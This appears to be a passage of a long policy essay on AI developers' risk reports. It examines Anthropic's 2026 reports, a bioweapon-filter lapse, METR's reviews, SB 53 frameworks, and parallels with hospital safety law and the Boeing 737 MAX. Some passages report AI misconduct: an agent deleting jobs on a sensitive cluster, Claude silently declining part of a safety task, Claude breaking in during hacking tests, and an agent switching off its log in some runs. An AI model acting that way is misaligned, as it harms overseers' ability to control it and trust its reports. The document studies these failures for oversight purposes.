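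An internal report that outsiders never read may have had a similar effect. Anthropic had completed it by April 2026, and it covered how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards. By August Anthropic was moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the risk report from a cybersecurity point of view. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks look harmless in any single request and can be detected only across many. The internal report may have persuaded the company, or the company may have asked for it because it already favored the change.

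### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It has chapters on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its most serious disclosure is about contractors at outside firms who talk with Claude and rate its answers so that Anthropic can train on their feedback.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on any of the contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

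The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so a dangerous request would have gone through without raising an alert. The outside firms did their own vetting of the contractors. Anthropic admits that many of these firms could not have screened out even someone seeking a known type of weapon, and that such a person could probably have got a job at one.

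Anthropic then searched for misuse by having a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, review what the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

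This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Such a person would have hidden best among the red-teamers, whose job was to ask for dangerous things, and Anthropic lists a red-teaming role as a way to gain access. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with writing a 186-page report.

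Anthropic also argues that the gap probably did little harm because most of the conversations were short, while building a weapon would take sustained help over weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because a group that already has most of what it needs may be stuck on one or two problems, and a single exchange might solve one of them. Both arguments could be right about different groups, so the short conversations are only modestly reassuring.

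Anthropic itself drew the more worrying inference, that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It therefore revised its February report, raising the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The misalignment rating rose by the same step in the same report, but because of the incidents in hacking tests.

A company lawyer would have had grounds to resist this correction, because California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and Anthropic was now saying in writing that one of its published ratings had been wrong. The law's good-faith exemption would probably cover the original rating, since nobody has suggested that the authors knew about the gap in February. Still, Anthropic made the correction while preparing to sell shares to the public, which is hard to reconcile with a simple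 theory that legal exposure makes companies hide their mistakes.

### Why the February report missed the gap

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came out while the filters were still off. By Anthropic's later account, the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning a place where misuse could happen. Even rigorous testing of the filters could have missed the problem, because the report left out a large group of users whom the filters didn't cover.

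The missing log made this harder to notice. The log would have been empty whether or not anybody was misusing the model, so an absence of alerts did not provide its usual reassurance. Rae and Alexander would call it probatively blind. But red-teamers had spent eleven months deliberately asking for harmful things, so anyone who looked up the alerts from their platform and found none should have been suspicious.

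The safeguards report that Karnofsky praised didn't prevent the gap either, which opened the same month Anthropic published the report. The restraint he described works only when somebody proposes an exemption. This exemption came from a setting, so nobody had to defend it.

The British nuclear regulator's approach might have caught the problem. It would turn "The filters run on all traffic" into a requirement that somebody has to check. Staff would list every route by which a person can reach the model, send a harmless test phrase through each one every week, and confirm that the filter blocks and logs it. The contractors' platforms would have failed in the first week if they had been on the list. Making the list is the hard part, and an outsider who asks "who else can use this?" may do it better than the people who built the system.

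The dates suggest that writing the reports did not bring the gap to light, since it ended in April 2026, two months after one report and four months before the next. News coverage and commentary on the August report don't explain how Anthropic found the gap. But in April an outsider also told Anthropic about another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password that lets software use the models, and had used it for work nobody had assigned them. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Investigating that incident would naturally have led staff to check the filters on those platforms, so the tip is more likely than the drafting of a report to have exposed the gap.

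For several other failures in the August report, it's clearer how Anthropic found out.

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Contractors used an API key they shouldn't have had | A tip from outside |
| An AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster | People noticed the deletion |
| Claude declined part of a safety research task without clearly saying so | An employee read through the work three days later |
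| Anthropic trained models on transcripts that it had meant to exclude | Staff were investigating a recent model's behavior |

No author discovered any of these problems while drafting. The report helped later, because Anthropic had to collect the failures in one place and describe them to outsiders. Anthropic says it did this partly to get other developers to check for the same gaps. An engineer at another company can read the report and check that same day whether any internal setting turns off both a filter and its log.

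ai.rud.is considers the incident descriptions the useful part of the document and the risk ratings the least interesting, because the descriptions are specific claims about a real system that could turn out to be false. A regulator could use the same passages. The dates, the number of people affected and the cause are all things an authority could ask Anthropic to prove. On this subject at least, the engineer and the regulator want the same paragraph.

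Mowshowitz had been skeptical of periodic risk reports but wrote that he had been wrong. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them publicly. His approval depends on the published failures being a representative sample, as Anthropic describes them. If the omitted failures are much worse, the sample would mislead readers even though everything in it is true.

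### Claude's review of the draft

Anthropic asked Claude to look for this kind of omission. The company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft chapter on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The written review fills about two pages of the published report.

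Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest, writing "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It then called the chapter candid and largely faithful to the internal record, and made three criticisms.

Two of them concern whether Anthropic can trust its own tests of Claude's behavior. Anthropic tries to keep test material out of its training data so that the tests remain meaningful. Claude wrote that the passage relying on this was "more reassuring than the full record supports", because the mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Mowshowitz, who had independently found the same part of the argument too confident, notes that Claude pointed to a failure described elsewhere in the report, when Anthropic trained on the transcripts by mistake. A careful reader could therefore have made part of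 this criticism from the public text by comparing a claim in one chapter with an incident in another.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made the third point, because it concerned an incident that Anthropic had redacted entirely. Claude rated the incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. It argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

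Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report with Claude's review included and the incident still redacted. The review did little to improve the chapter, but engineers who read both learn which passage to discount, and regulators learn that a redacted incident exists and can ask for it. That last point is probably the review's most practical result.

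It is less clear how much weight the favorable part of the review deserves. Claude was assessing the results of the same training process that produced it, so any blind spot from that training could affect both Claude and the models it reviewed. Anthropic also chose the question, supplied the records and decided to publish the answer. The criticisms are more credible than the praise because they embarrassed Anthropic, which had commissioned the review, and because readers can partly confirm them.

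A rival's model would not share Claude's training, but no company is likely to let it read internal messages. Anthropic could instead test how well Claude reviews by planting twenty errors in a draft, such as a missing incident or a misquoted test result, and counting how many Claude finds in 24 minutes. Claude's verdict of "largely faithful" would be strong evidence if it caught eighteen of them but weak evidence if it caught six.

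### A rating that its own argument doesn't support

Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The disagreement shows in the published text, where Anthropic rated the risk "low" but wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Anthropic explained the difference as extra caution after the recent incidents.

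Anthropic set out the argument as eight numbered claims, so readers can check whether they are consistent. In the eighth, it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, in which somebody makes a model harmful on purpose, as "low". Mowshowitz pointed out that the overall risk must then be at least "low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic might reply that its "very low" rating covers only accidental misalignment, the subject of the rest of its analysis. But then the rating would cover less than the chapter's title, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", suggests.

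The chapter also identifies its most important claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did, and the first limitation it lists is that this claim could be wrong. Mowshowitz complained, however, that the report concedes several of his objections and then keeps its conclusions unchanged. He finished the chapter slightly less convinced that the risk was low, because he assumed that Anthropic had used its best arguments and he had expected better ones.

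The weapons chapter allows a similar check with numbers. For novel weapons, Anthropic estimates three probabilities for each group with enough resources to try, and multiplying them gives the chance of a catastrophe.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The group tries to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% | 20% |
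| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten groups | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cites figures as low as 1 in 20,000. He asked how many groups Anthropic had in mind, and the answer seems to be about ten, since the last row matches both figures. The number of groups deserves more attention than the percentages because better AI could increase it. With fifty capable groups, the high estimate would be about 1 in 10 per decade. Mowshowitz accepts that a catastrophe is unlikely while only a few groups have the resources, but he expects that to change if AI makes the work much easier. He also considers several of the percentages too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

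A rating of "low" alone would have given him nothing to dispute. The ratings have no strict definitions, as he also noted, so a regulator can't test them and an engineer can't tell what would change them. The three percentages are rough guesses, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the result changes.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic has had outside reviewers since the pilot. METR, the evaluation group that later estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, has published three reviews of the company's risk reports.

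| Review | Anthropic document | What METR saw beyond the public text | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted draft and other material | Agreed with the level of risk, doubted some of the arguments |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft of the internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed with the level of risk, found several subclaims weak |
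| May 2026 | Chapter on automated research in the February 2026 report | Additional private material, and some from an earlier review | The chapter doesn't adequately support its conclusion |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's claim that its verdict on sabotage would also hold for future models within a stated scope. Bowman and colleagues report that METR and an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety arguments both agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk but expressed doubts about parts of the reasoning. Anthropic gave both teams all of the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. It then edited the report in response to their reviews.

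Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 made much the same argument about a stronger model. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it also wrote that several subclaims were weak and needed more analysis and experiments, and that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

That admission is a problem for anyone who wants such a report to guide a release, because nobody has weeks of uneventful public use to cite before launch. Relying on that record also resembles the reasoning about the Nimrod, whose 30 years of flying persuaded people that it was "safe anyway". But METR said how much it was relying on the record, so a reader can set that evidence aside. The remaining evidence is an argument that METR found incomplete and some of METR's own measurements. These include estimates of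 how long a software task the model can complete, which METR hadn't collected for this review (METR, 2026).

In May METR withheld its endorsement for the first time. The February report had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR (2026) did not think the chapter adequately supported this claim. A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it, but a reader who saw only the risk rating would not have known that the argument was in question.

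One problem was that the case relied heavily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses. A sample that small can't establish much. Even if all 16 had been picked at random and had given the same answer, as many as 17% of the staff could have disagreed with them. Employees also have reasons to be biased about their company's models, although the direction of the bias isn't obvious. They might play down a dangerous ability or exaggerate an impressive one.

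METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This is good practice for a reviewer that depends on the company for access, because readers can see whether the criticism became milder.

By August, Anthropic had a better measure than a survey, a test called CoBench that tracks how often a model can find the root cause of problems the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally, scored 62.8%.

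Anthropic named a figure before any model reached it, so readers can see that Model 2 is about 22 points short and can track the gap as it closes. The test left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which makes that model look weaker than it is and may explain why its successor did no better. It is also unclear why the threshold should be 85% and not 70%. But these objections concern a measurement, so they are easier to settle than a disagreement about what 16 colleagues meant. METR's criticism may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have needed a new test anyway. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying that its most concrete older tests no longer captured improvements. Anthropic rated the risk "low" and said it was less confident than in earlier reports.

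Other parts of the August report show less progress since February. The same chapter considers whether AI might speed up fields such as robotics, but its estimate of a 10% acceleration in robotics comes from a single interview, which is even weaker evidence than the survey.

METR's three reviews covered sabotage and automated research, so none examined the biological filters, which were off during the first two. An outside reviewer of the weapons chapter might have asked about the contractors, but METR's record shows only that it is good at finding weak arguments, and the problem here was a missing fact. Reviewers who work mainly from a company's draft and its answers to their questions will tend to find faults in what the company wrote, and would need to examine the systems themselves to find what it forgot. A METR staff member did this for another safeguard, Anthropic's internal monitoring,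 testing it for three weeks in February and March 2026. Anthropic has since fixed some of the flaws the tester found.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its new power to request an outside review of the August report, although Anthropic has written rules for choosing the reviewers and giving them access. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should request one next time.

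## Writing separate documents for the regulator and the engineers

Anthropic admitted the gap in its biological filters in a risk report written under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. California can hold the company to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A company that divides its documents this way can give the regulator firm statements to check and let its engineers write frankly about hazards elsewhere. Large firms that keep separate accounts for investors and the tax authority do much the same.

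In Farrell and Gibbons's model, separation helps when a company would be honest with its engineers in private but not in front of the regulator. But California's Attorney General, like anyone else, can read Anthropic's voluntary policy and the public versions of its risk reports. The voluntary policy differs from Anthropic's other framework mainly in that the law doesn't require Anthropic to follow it. Keeping the two separate therefore protects Anthropic more from fines for breaking its commitments than from the consequences of admitting a problem.

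### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published the compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the new framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the older policy would set out what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

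Anthropic gives two more reasons in the July 2026 version of the policy. It wants the policy to focus on its most important measures rather than cover every legal obligation. It also uses "catastrophic risk" differently from the law, to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. If someone used a model to make a nerve agent and killed 60 people, that would be a catastrophe under SB 53, whose threshold is 50 casualties, but probably not under Anthropic's policy.

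The table compares how the two frameworks treat chemical and biological weapons. The right-hand column draws on Anthropic's announcement, the law and Gallagher's reading, for the Midas Project, of the compliance framework.

| Clause | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | The most severe; for novel weapons, at least comparable to COVID-19 | SB 53's definition: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
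| Weapons covered | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Threshold | For known weapons, significant help to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree; for novel ones, replacing scarce world-leading experts | A system of risk tiers |
| Safeguards | Filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, controlled exemptions, bug bounties, security controls | A description of the approach, with no binding safeguards attached to the tiers |
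| Changes | New version and change log by the date it takes effect | New version and reasons within 30 days, if the change is material |
| If Anthropic breaks it | Internal investigation; the board hears of serious cases | Up to $1 million per violation |

An engineer would learn more from the left-hand column and could ask whether a new filter is as robust as the first one, or whether undergraduates are the right people to worry about. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and objects that Anthropic's detailed commitments aren't legally binding, while its binding ones are vague. She adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

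Her description of the result is fair, but the intention is harder to establish, because a company that wanted one short document for several legal systems might have written something similar. The difference in definitions is a weak defense because a single document can include two definitions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes SB 53's definition in a footnote and says that the framework covers those risks and others. Anthropic's wish to keep its policy focused is a better reason for separate documents. Offshore safety cases grew to a thousand pages partly because every specialist at the regulator needed something from them.

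Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain the filters, yet for eleven months they did not run on contractors' conversations. If the policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the Attorney General could have asked whether the company broke it between January and April 2026. Anthropic might have answered that the policy allows exemptions for trusted users, though the company had never decided to exempt 50,000 contractors. Because the two documents are separate, the legal question instead depends on the compliance framework, which is much harder to break if its tiers carry no binding safeguards.

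A defender of separation could reply that Anthropic told the public about the lapse, which it might not have done if that meant admitting to a violation. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the policy commits Anthropic either to keep to that description or to "track and report" noteworthy deviations. Deviating from the framework is an offense under SB 53, whereas under the policy Anthropic has to explain a deviation in its next report. That explanation is more useful to engineers, and the law gives no one a strong reason to write it. But disclosing the lapse still carried some legal risk, because the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to the compliance framework. Separation can therefore be only part of the reason Anthropic disclosed it.

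Some hazards may get less attention because each document omits them on the assumption that the other covers them. The compliance framework covers hacking, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy had dropped all three without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic no longer thought them likely to cause a catastrophe. Claude's break-ins during hacking tests then became Anthropic's most embarrassing incidents of 2026. The company covered them at length elsewhere, but neither document tied a detailed public threshold for hacking to a binding safeguard.

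### Why a law that enforces promises can shrink them

According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much to promise on each, so any promise beyond the minimum can only add to the developer's legal risk.

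Suppose a company makes ten precise promises, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year through some oversight. The chance that at least one fails is about 40%. If the company publishes only three of them, the chance falls to 14%, even though it runs its safeguards as before. It could also keep all ten but make them too vague for anyone to prove a breach. The company gets no legal credit for publishing the other seven promises or for making its promises precise.

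California's enforcement of the law adds to this incentive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A journalist can catch a company breaking a promise to run a named test before every release, but not a promise to take appropriate measures. A company that published precise promises would therefore face more accusations than a vaguer rival with the same safety record, as happened to OpenAI over one line in its framework.

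Anthropic had expected the law to work differently. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the law would formalize practices it already followed, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its December announcement, it wrote that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such commitments later. By then Anthropic had decided to keep the policy outside the law, and two months later it openly removed the implied promise to pause, discussing the change at length. Even if the policy had been legally binding, SB 53 would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published its reasons. Keeping the policy voluntary therefore mattered less for that promise than for the ones Anthropic kept.

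The effect of enforcement varies. xAI put two numerical limits in the framework it wrote for SB 53, though it could have left both out. One was the limit on dishonesty that it had already broken. The other required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI had removed both by the end of June 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though with "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. This is roughly what one would expect from a law that requires companies to cover certain topics and punishes them for breaking their commitments.

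A legislature could weaken the incentive by setting a higher minimum, because a company can't gain by cutting what the law requires. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" is a small step in this direction. Gallagher wants a specialist body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. She also gives the best objection, from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know the right standards. A standards board can revise its rules faster than a legislature, but it would still have struggled to keep up between February and July 2026, when Anthropic alone published five versions of its policy.

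### One document or two at the other developers

| Developer | Frameworks in 2026 | Relation to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two, since December 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework is binding; Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary |
| OpenAI | Two, since May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework is binding; Preparedness Framework goes further |
| Google | Apparently one | No separate compliance framework |
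| Meta | Apparently one, plus a report for each model | No separate compliance framework announced |
| xAI | One | Says in the framework that it complies with SB 53 |

OpenAI says it designed its second document, the governance framework, to meet "baseline legal requirements". On the page announcing it, OpenAI wrote that the document applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework's approach. Readers have to compare the two texts to find out which parts OpenAI considered irrelevant.

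Meta replaced its earlier framework in April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announces the new one and promises a report on each advanced model, including why Meta released it and where the evaluations fell short. Meta doesn't mention California's law in the announcement, but it names no other document that could serve as its framework.

Google took a similar course. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher tentatively welcomes the lack of a separate compliance framework and calls the split at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. The researcher also likes much of Google's April 2026 revision, including new thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and stronger defenses against insiders.

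Google's single document also shows what engineers may lose when nobody separates them from the lawyers. The promise at issue in the Deep Think dispute required new evaluations when a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published two months after that dispute, adds the condition that Google must believe the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for considering the model's risks acceptable. An outsider could see that the updated Deep Think scored far higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had evaluated, but can't see what Google believes. The condition makes some sense, because a model that gets much better at puzzles may be no more dangerous. It also resembles the test in the EU's Code of Practice, so Google may have added it for European regulators and not because of the dispute.

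The framework's new section addresses internal governance, as SB 53 requires, but its three sentences are general enough to fit almost any large company. Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says that it allocates responsibilities across the organization. As the GovAI researcher pointed out, the section doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

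Five companies are too few to show which arrangement is better. Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy even though the law didn't enforce it, so separating the documents doesn't guarantee that the engineers' document will stay strong. Google strengthened some parts of its single framework and weakened others. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has its original line about misalignment safeguards, which an engineer could use, only because the company wrote its vaguer legal promises elsewhere.

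### Protected analysis in American hospitals

The AI developers' voluntary documents have no legal protection, so a plaintiff can use them as evidence. Hospitals in the United States have a stronger form of separation. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 American hospital patients a year. Staff who analyzed an error risked writing something the patient's lawyer could use as evidence. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

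The Act lets a hospital send its analysis of errors to a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects such material from many hospitals and advises them on it. Analysis that the hospital prepares for this purpose and sends becomes "patient safety work product". Courts generally can't admit it as evidence or order the hospital to hand it over, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The protection also covers the hospital's deliberations within its system for reporting to the organization. It does not cover medical records, billing information, other original records, or anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from that system.

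Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose because two vials look alike.

| Document | Protected? |
|---|---|
| The patient's chart, showing the dose | No |
| An incident report that state law requires | No |
| The staff's analysis of why the vials were confused, prepared for and sent to the safety organization | Yes |

The patient can use the chart to prove what happened, and the state can check that the hospital reported it. The staff can write that the pharmacy had ignored two earlier complaints about the vials, and they don't have to give that statement to a lawyer. But the patient's lawyer may never learn about the complaints unless they are also in an ordinary record.

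Hospitals soon tried to use one document for both purposes. Some put every incident report into the protected system, including reports that state law required them to keep, and claimed that they were all privileged. In May 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that a record a hospital creates to meet an outside obligation is not protected, even if the hospital also sends it to a safety organization. The hospital can still write a separate, protected analysis of the same event. The department suggested keeping the two kinds of record in separate systems.

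The Florida Supreme Court took the same side in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* in January 2017. Marie Charles's family sued the hospital after she suffered a severe neurological injury there. They asked for its records of adverse incidents, which patients in Florida have had a constitutional right to see since 2004. The hospital withheld some of the reports, arguing that it had collected them in its protected system and sent them to a safety organization. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed because Florida law required hospitals to create and keep such records, so they weren't protected work product, and because the federal Act did not override the patients' right.

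This closed a loophole, since a hospital could otherwise have hidden any required report by mailing a copy to a safety organization. But it also left hospitals unsure what they could safely write. A state can require them to keep a record that no official ever collects, and under the Florida ruling such a record loses its protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court took a broader view in a case involving the hospital group BayCare, holding that a document can qualify for protection even if it isn't solely for a safety organization. A nurse writing about a mistake can't be expected to know which court will decide whether her report is protected.

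Some evidence suggests that hospitals find the system useful. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals worked with a safety organization, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent later events. This is the hospitals' own opinion, and those that found the feedback useless may have stopped working with one. Many also told the inspector general that they were uncertain about the legal protections.

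Evidence on whether patients became safer is mixed. The inspector general's reviewers estimated that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered some harm from their care in October 2008, just before the federal rules for safety organizations took effect. Ten years later the figure was 25%. A 2022 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which tracked a fixed list of 21 kinds of harm, found much larger improvements. Among heart attack patients, for example, adverse events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays between 2010 and 2019. Neither comparison can isolate the Act's effect, because hospitals also faced new payment penalties and adopted electronic records in those years.

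Fear of lawsuits may also have been a smaller obstacle than Congress assumed. Using the 2008 cases, the inspector general found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of harmful events. For around six in ten of all the events, staff hadn't thought the event was reportable. Legal protection doesn't help when staff don't realize there is something to report. GM's engineers had the same difficulty when they classed a stalling car as an inconvenience.

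The Act protects analysis but leaves the facts open, so the regulator and the patient can rely on the same chart as the staff. Anthropic and OpenAI instead separate the promises they can be fined for breaking from their other promises. This doesn't protect engineers who write down a doubt, or assure the regulator that the binding document contains all the facts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a change to the engineers' record doesn't reach the regulator's. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail without a command from the pilots.

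In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees each time. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor, one measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the other measuring the force of the maneuver. After flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the requirement for a high force. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

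In June 2020, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) any certification documents that detailed the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had already found in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have examined the system more closely if they had understood it.

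In its final report of September 2020, the House Transportation Committee described internal Boeing records of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds, and the company didn't tell the FAA about the test.

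The committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed what to call the system. They worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, while still calling it MCAS inside the company. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator.

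On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The following March, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

Concealment from the regulator doesn't fully explain the gap between the two records. In March 2016, on the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. Messages he sent that November suggest he had only just learned that it now worked at low speed. Prosecutors charged him with deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. If he didn't know, Boeing hadn't told the person describing the aircraft to the regulator about the change.

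An accurate file might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing's engineers reviewed the stronger version and concluded that it didn't raise the hazard rating, and the FAA might have accepted the same reasoning. But 2.5 degrees is more than four times 0.6, and a specialist who saw both numbers would at least have had a reason to ask what a faulty sensor could now do. The two records diverged through ordinary changes during development, even though Boeing had no law protecting its internal analysis and no policy of writing a frank document for engineers and a formal one for the FAA. Such changes happen far more often to AI models than to aircraft.

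### What should connect the two documents

Separate documents work best for opinions and doubts, such as an engineer's guess about why a safeguard failed. A regulator can rarely enforce a guess, and the engineer may not write it down if a prosecutor will read it first. Separate documents work badly for facts both readers depend on, such as how far MCAS could move the stabilizer or which users a filter covers. A regulator whose document is out of date on such a fact will approve a system that has since changed.

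This suggests that the documents need only a fairly limited link. Whenever engineers change a limit, a safeguard or its coverage, they should have to check whether the regulator's document still describes the system correctly, and correct it before the change takes effect. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to give the FAA's certification engineers the figure of 2.5 degrees in March 2016. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing changes is a weaker version of the rule, but Anthropic can reword a threshold in its voluntary policy without triggering the deadline if the compliance framework stays the same.

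The link also has to cover hazards that appear in only one document. A company could list, by title, every serious hazard that its engineers are tracking but the compliance document omits. The regulator could then ask about an entry without receiving the engineers' full discussion. Boeing's list would have included an entry for slow pilot reactions to MCAS. A list like this would not have helped with Anthropic's missing filters, because no one at the company had noticed the hazard.

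Somebody independent should compare the two documents. Anthropic already has an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its voluntary policy, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor will check whether it complied with its legal framework, but neither has the job of comparing the documents. An auditor could do so by picking twenty facts from the compliance document, looking each one up in the engineers' records and reporting how many matched. This would partly answer Gallagher's objection that an audit against a thin framework is easy to pass, since the auditor would check whether the framework fits the system as well as whether the company follows it.

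An engineer who knows that an auditor will compare her notes with a legal filing may start to write defensively, as a lawyer would. The hospitals' Act suggests a partial solution, which is to open the facts to comparison and protect the analysis. The auditor would need to see that the agent switched off its log in 4 of 50 runs, but not the engineer's theory about who should have caught it. However, some sentences contain both facts and analysis, and the Florida courts took years to decide which category a handful of incident reports belonged in.

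## Keeping one safety record and giving each reader a version

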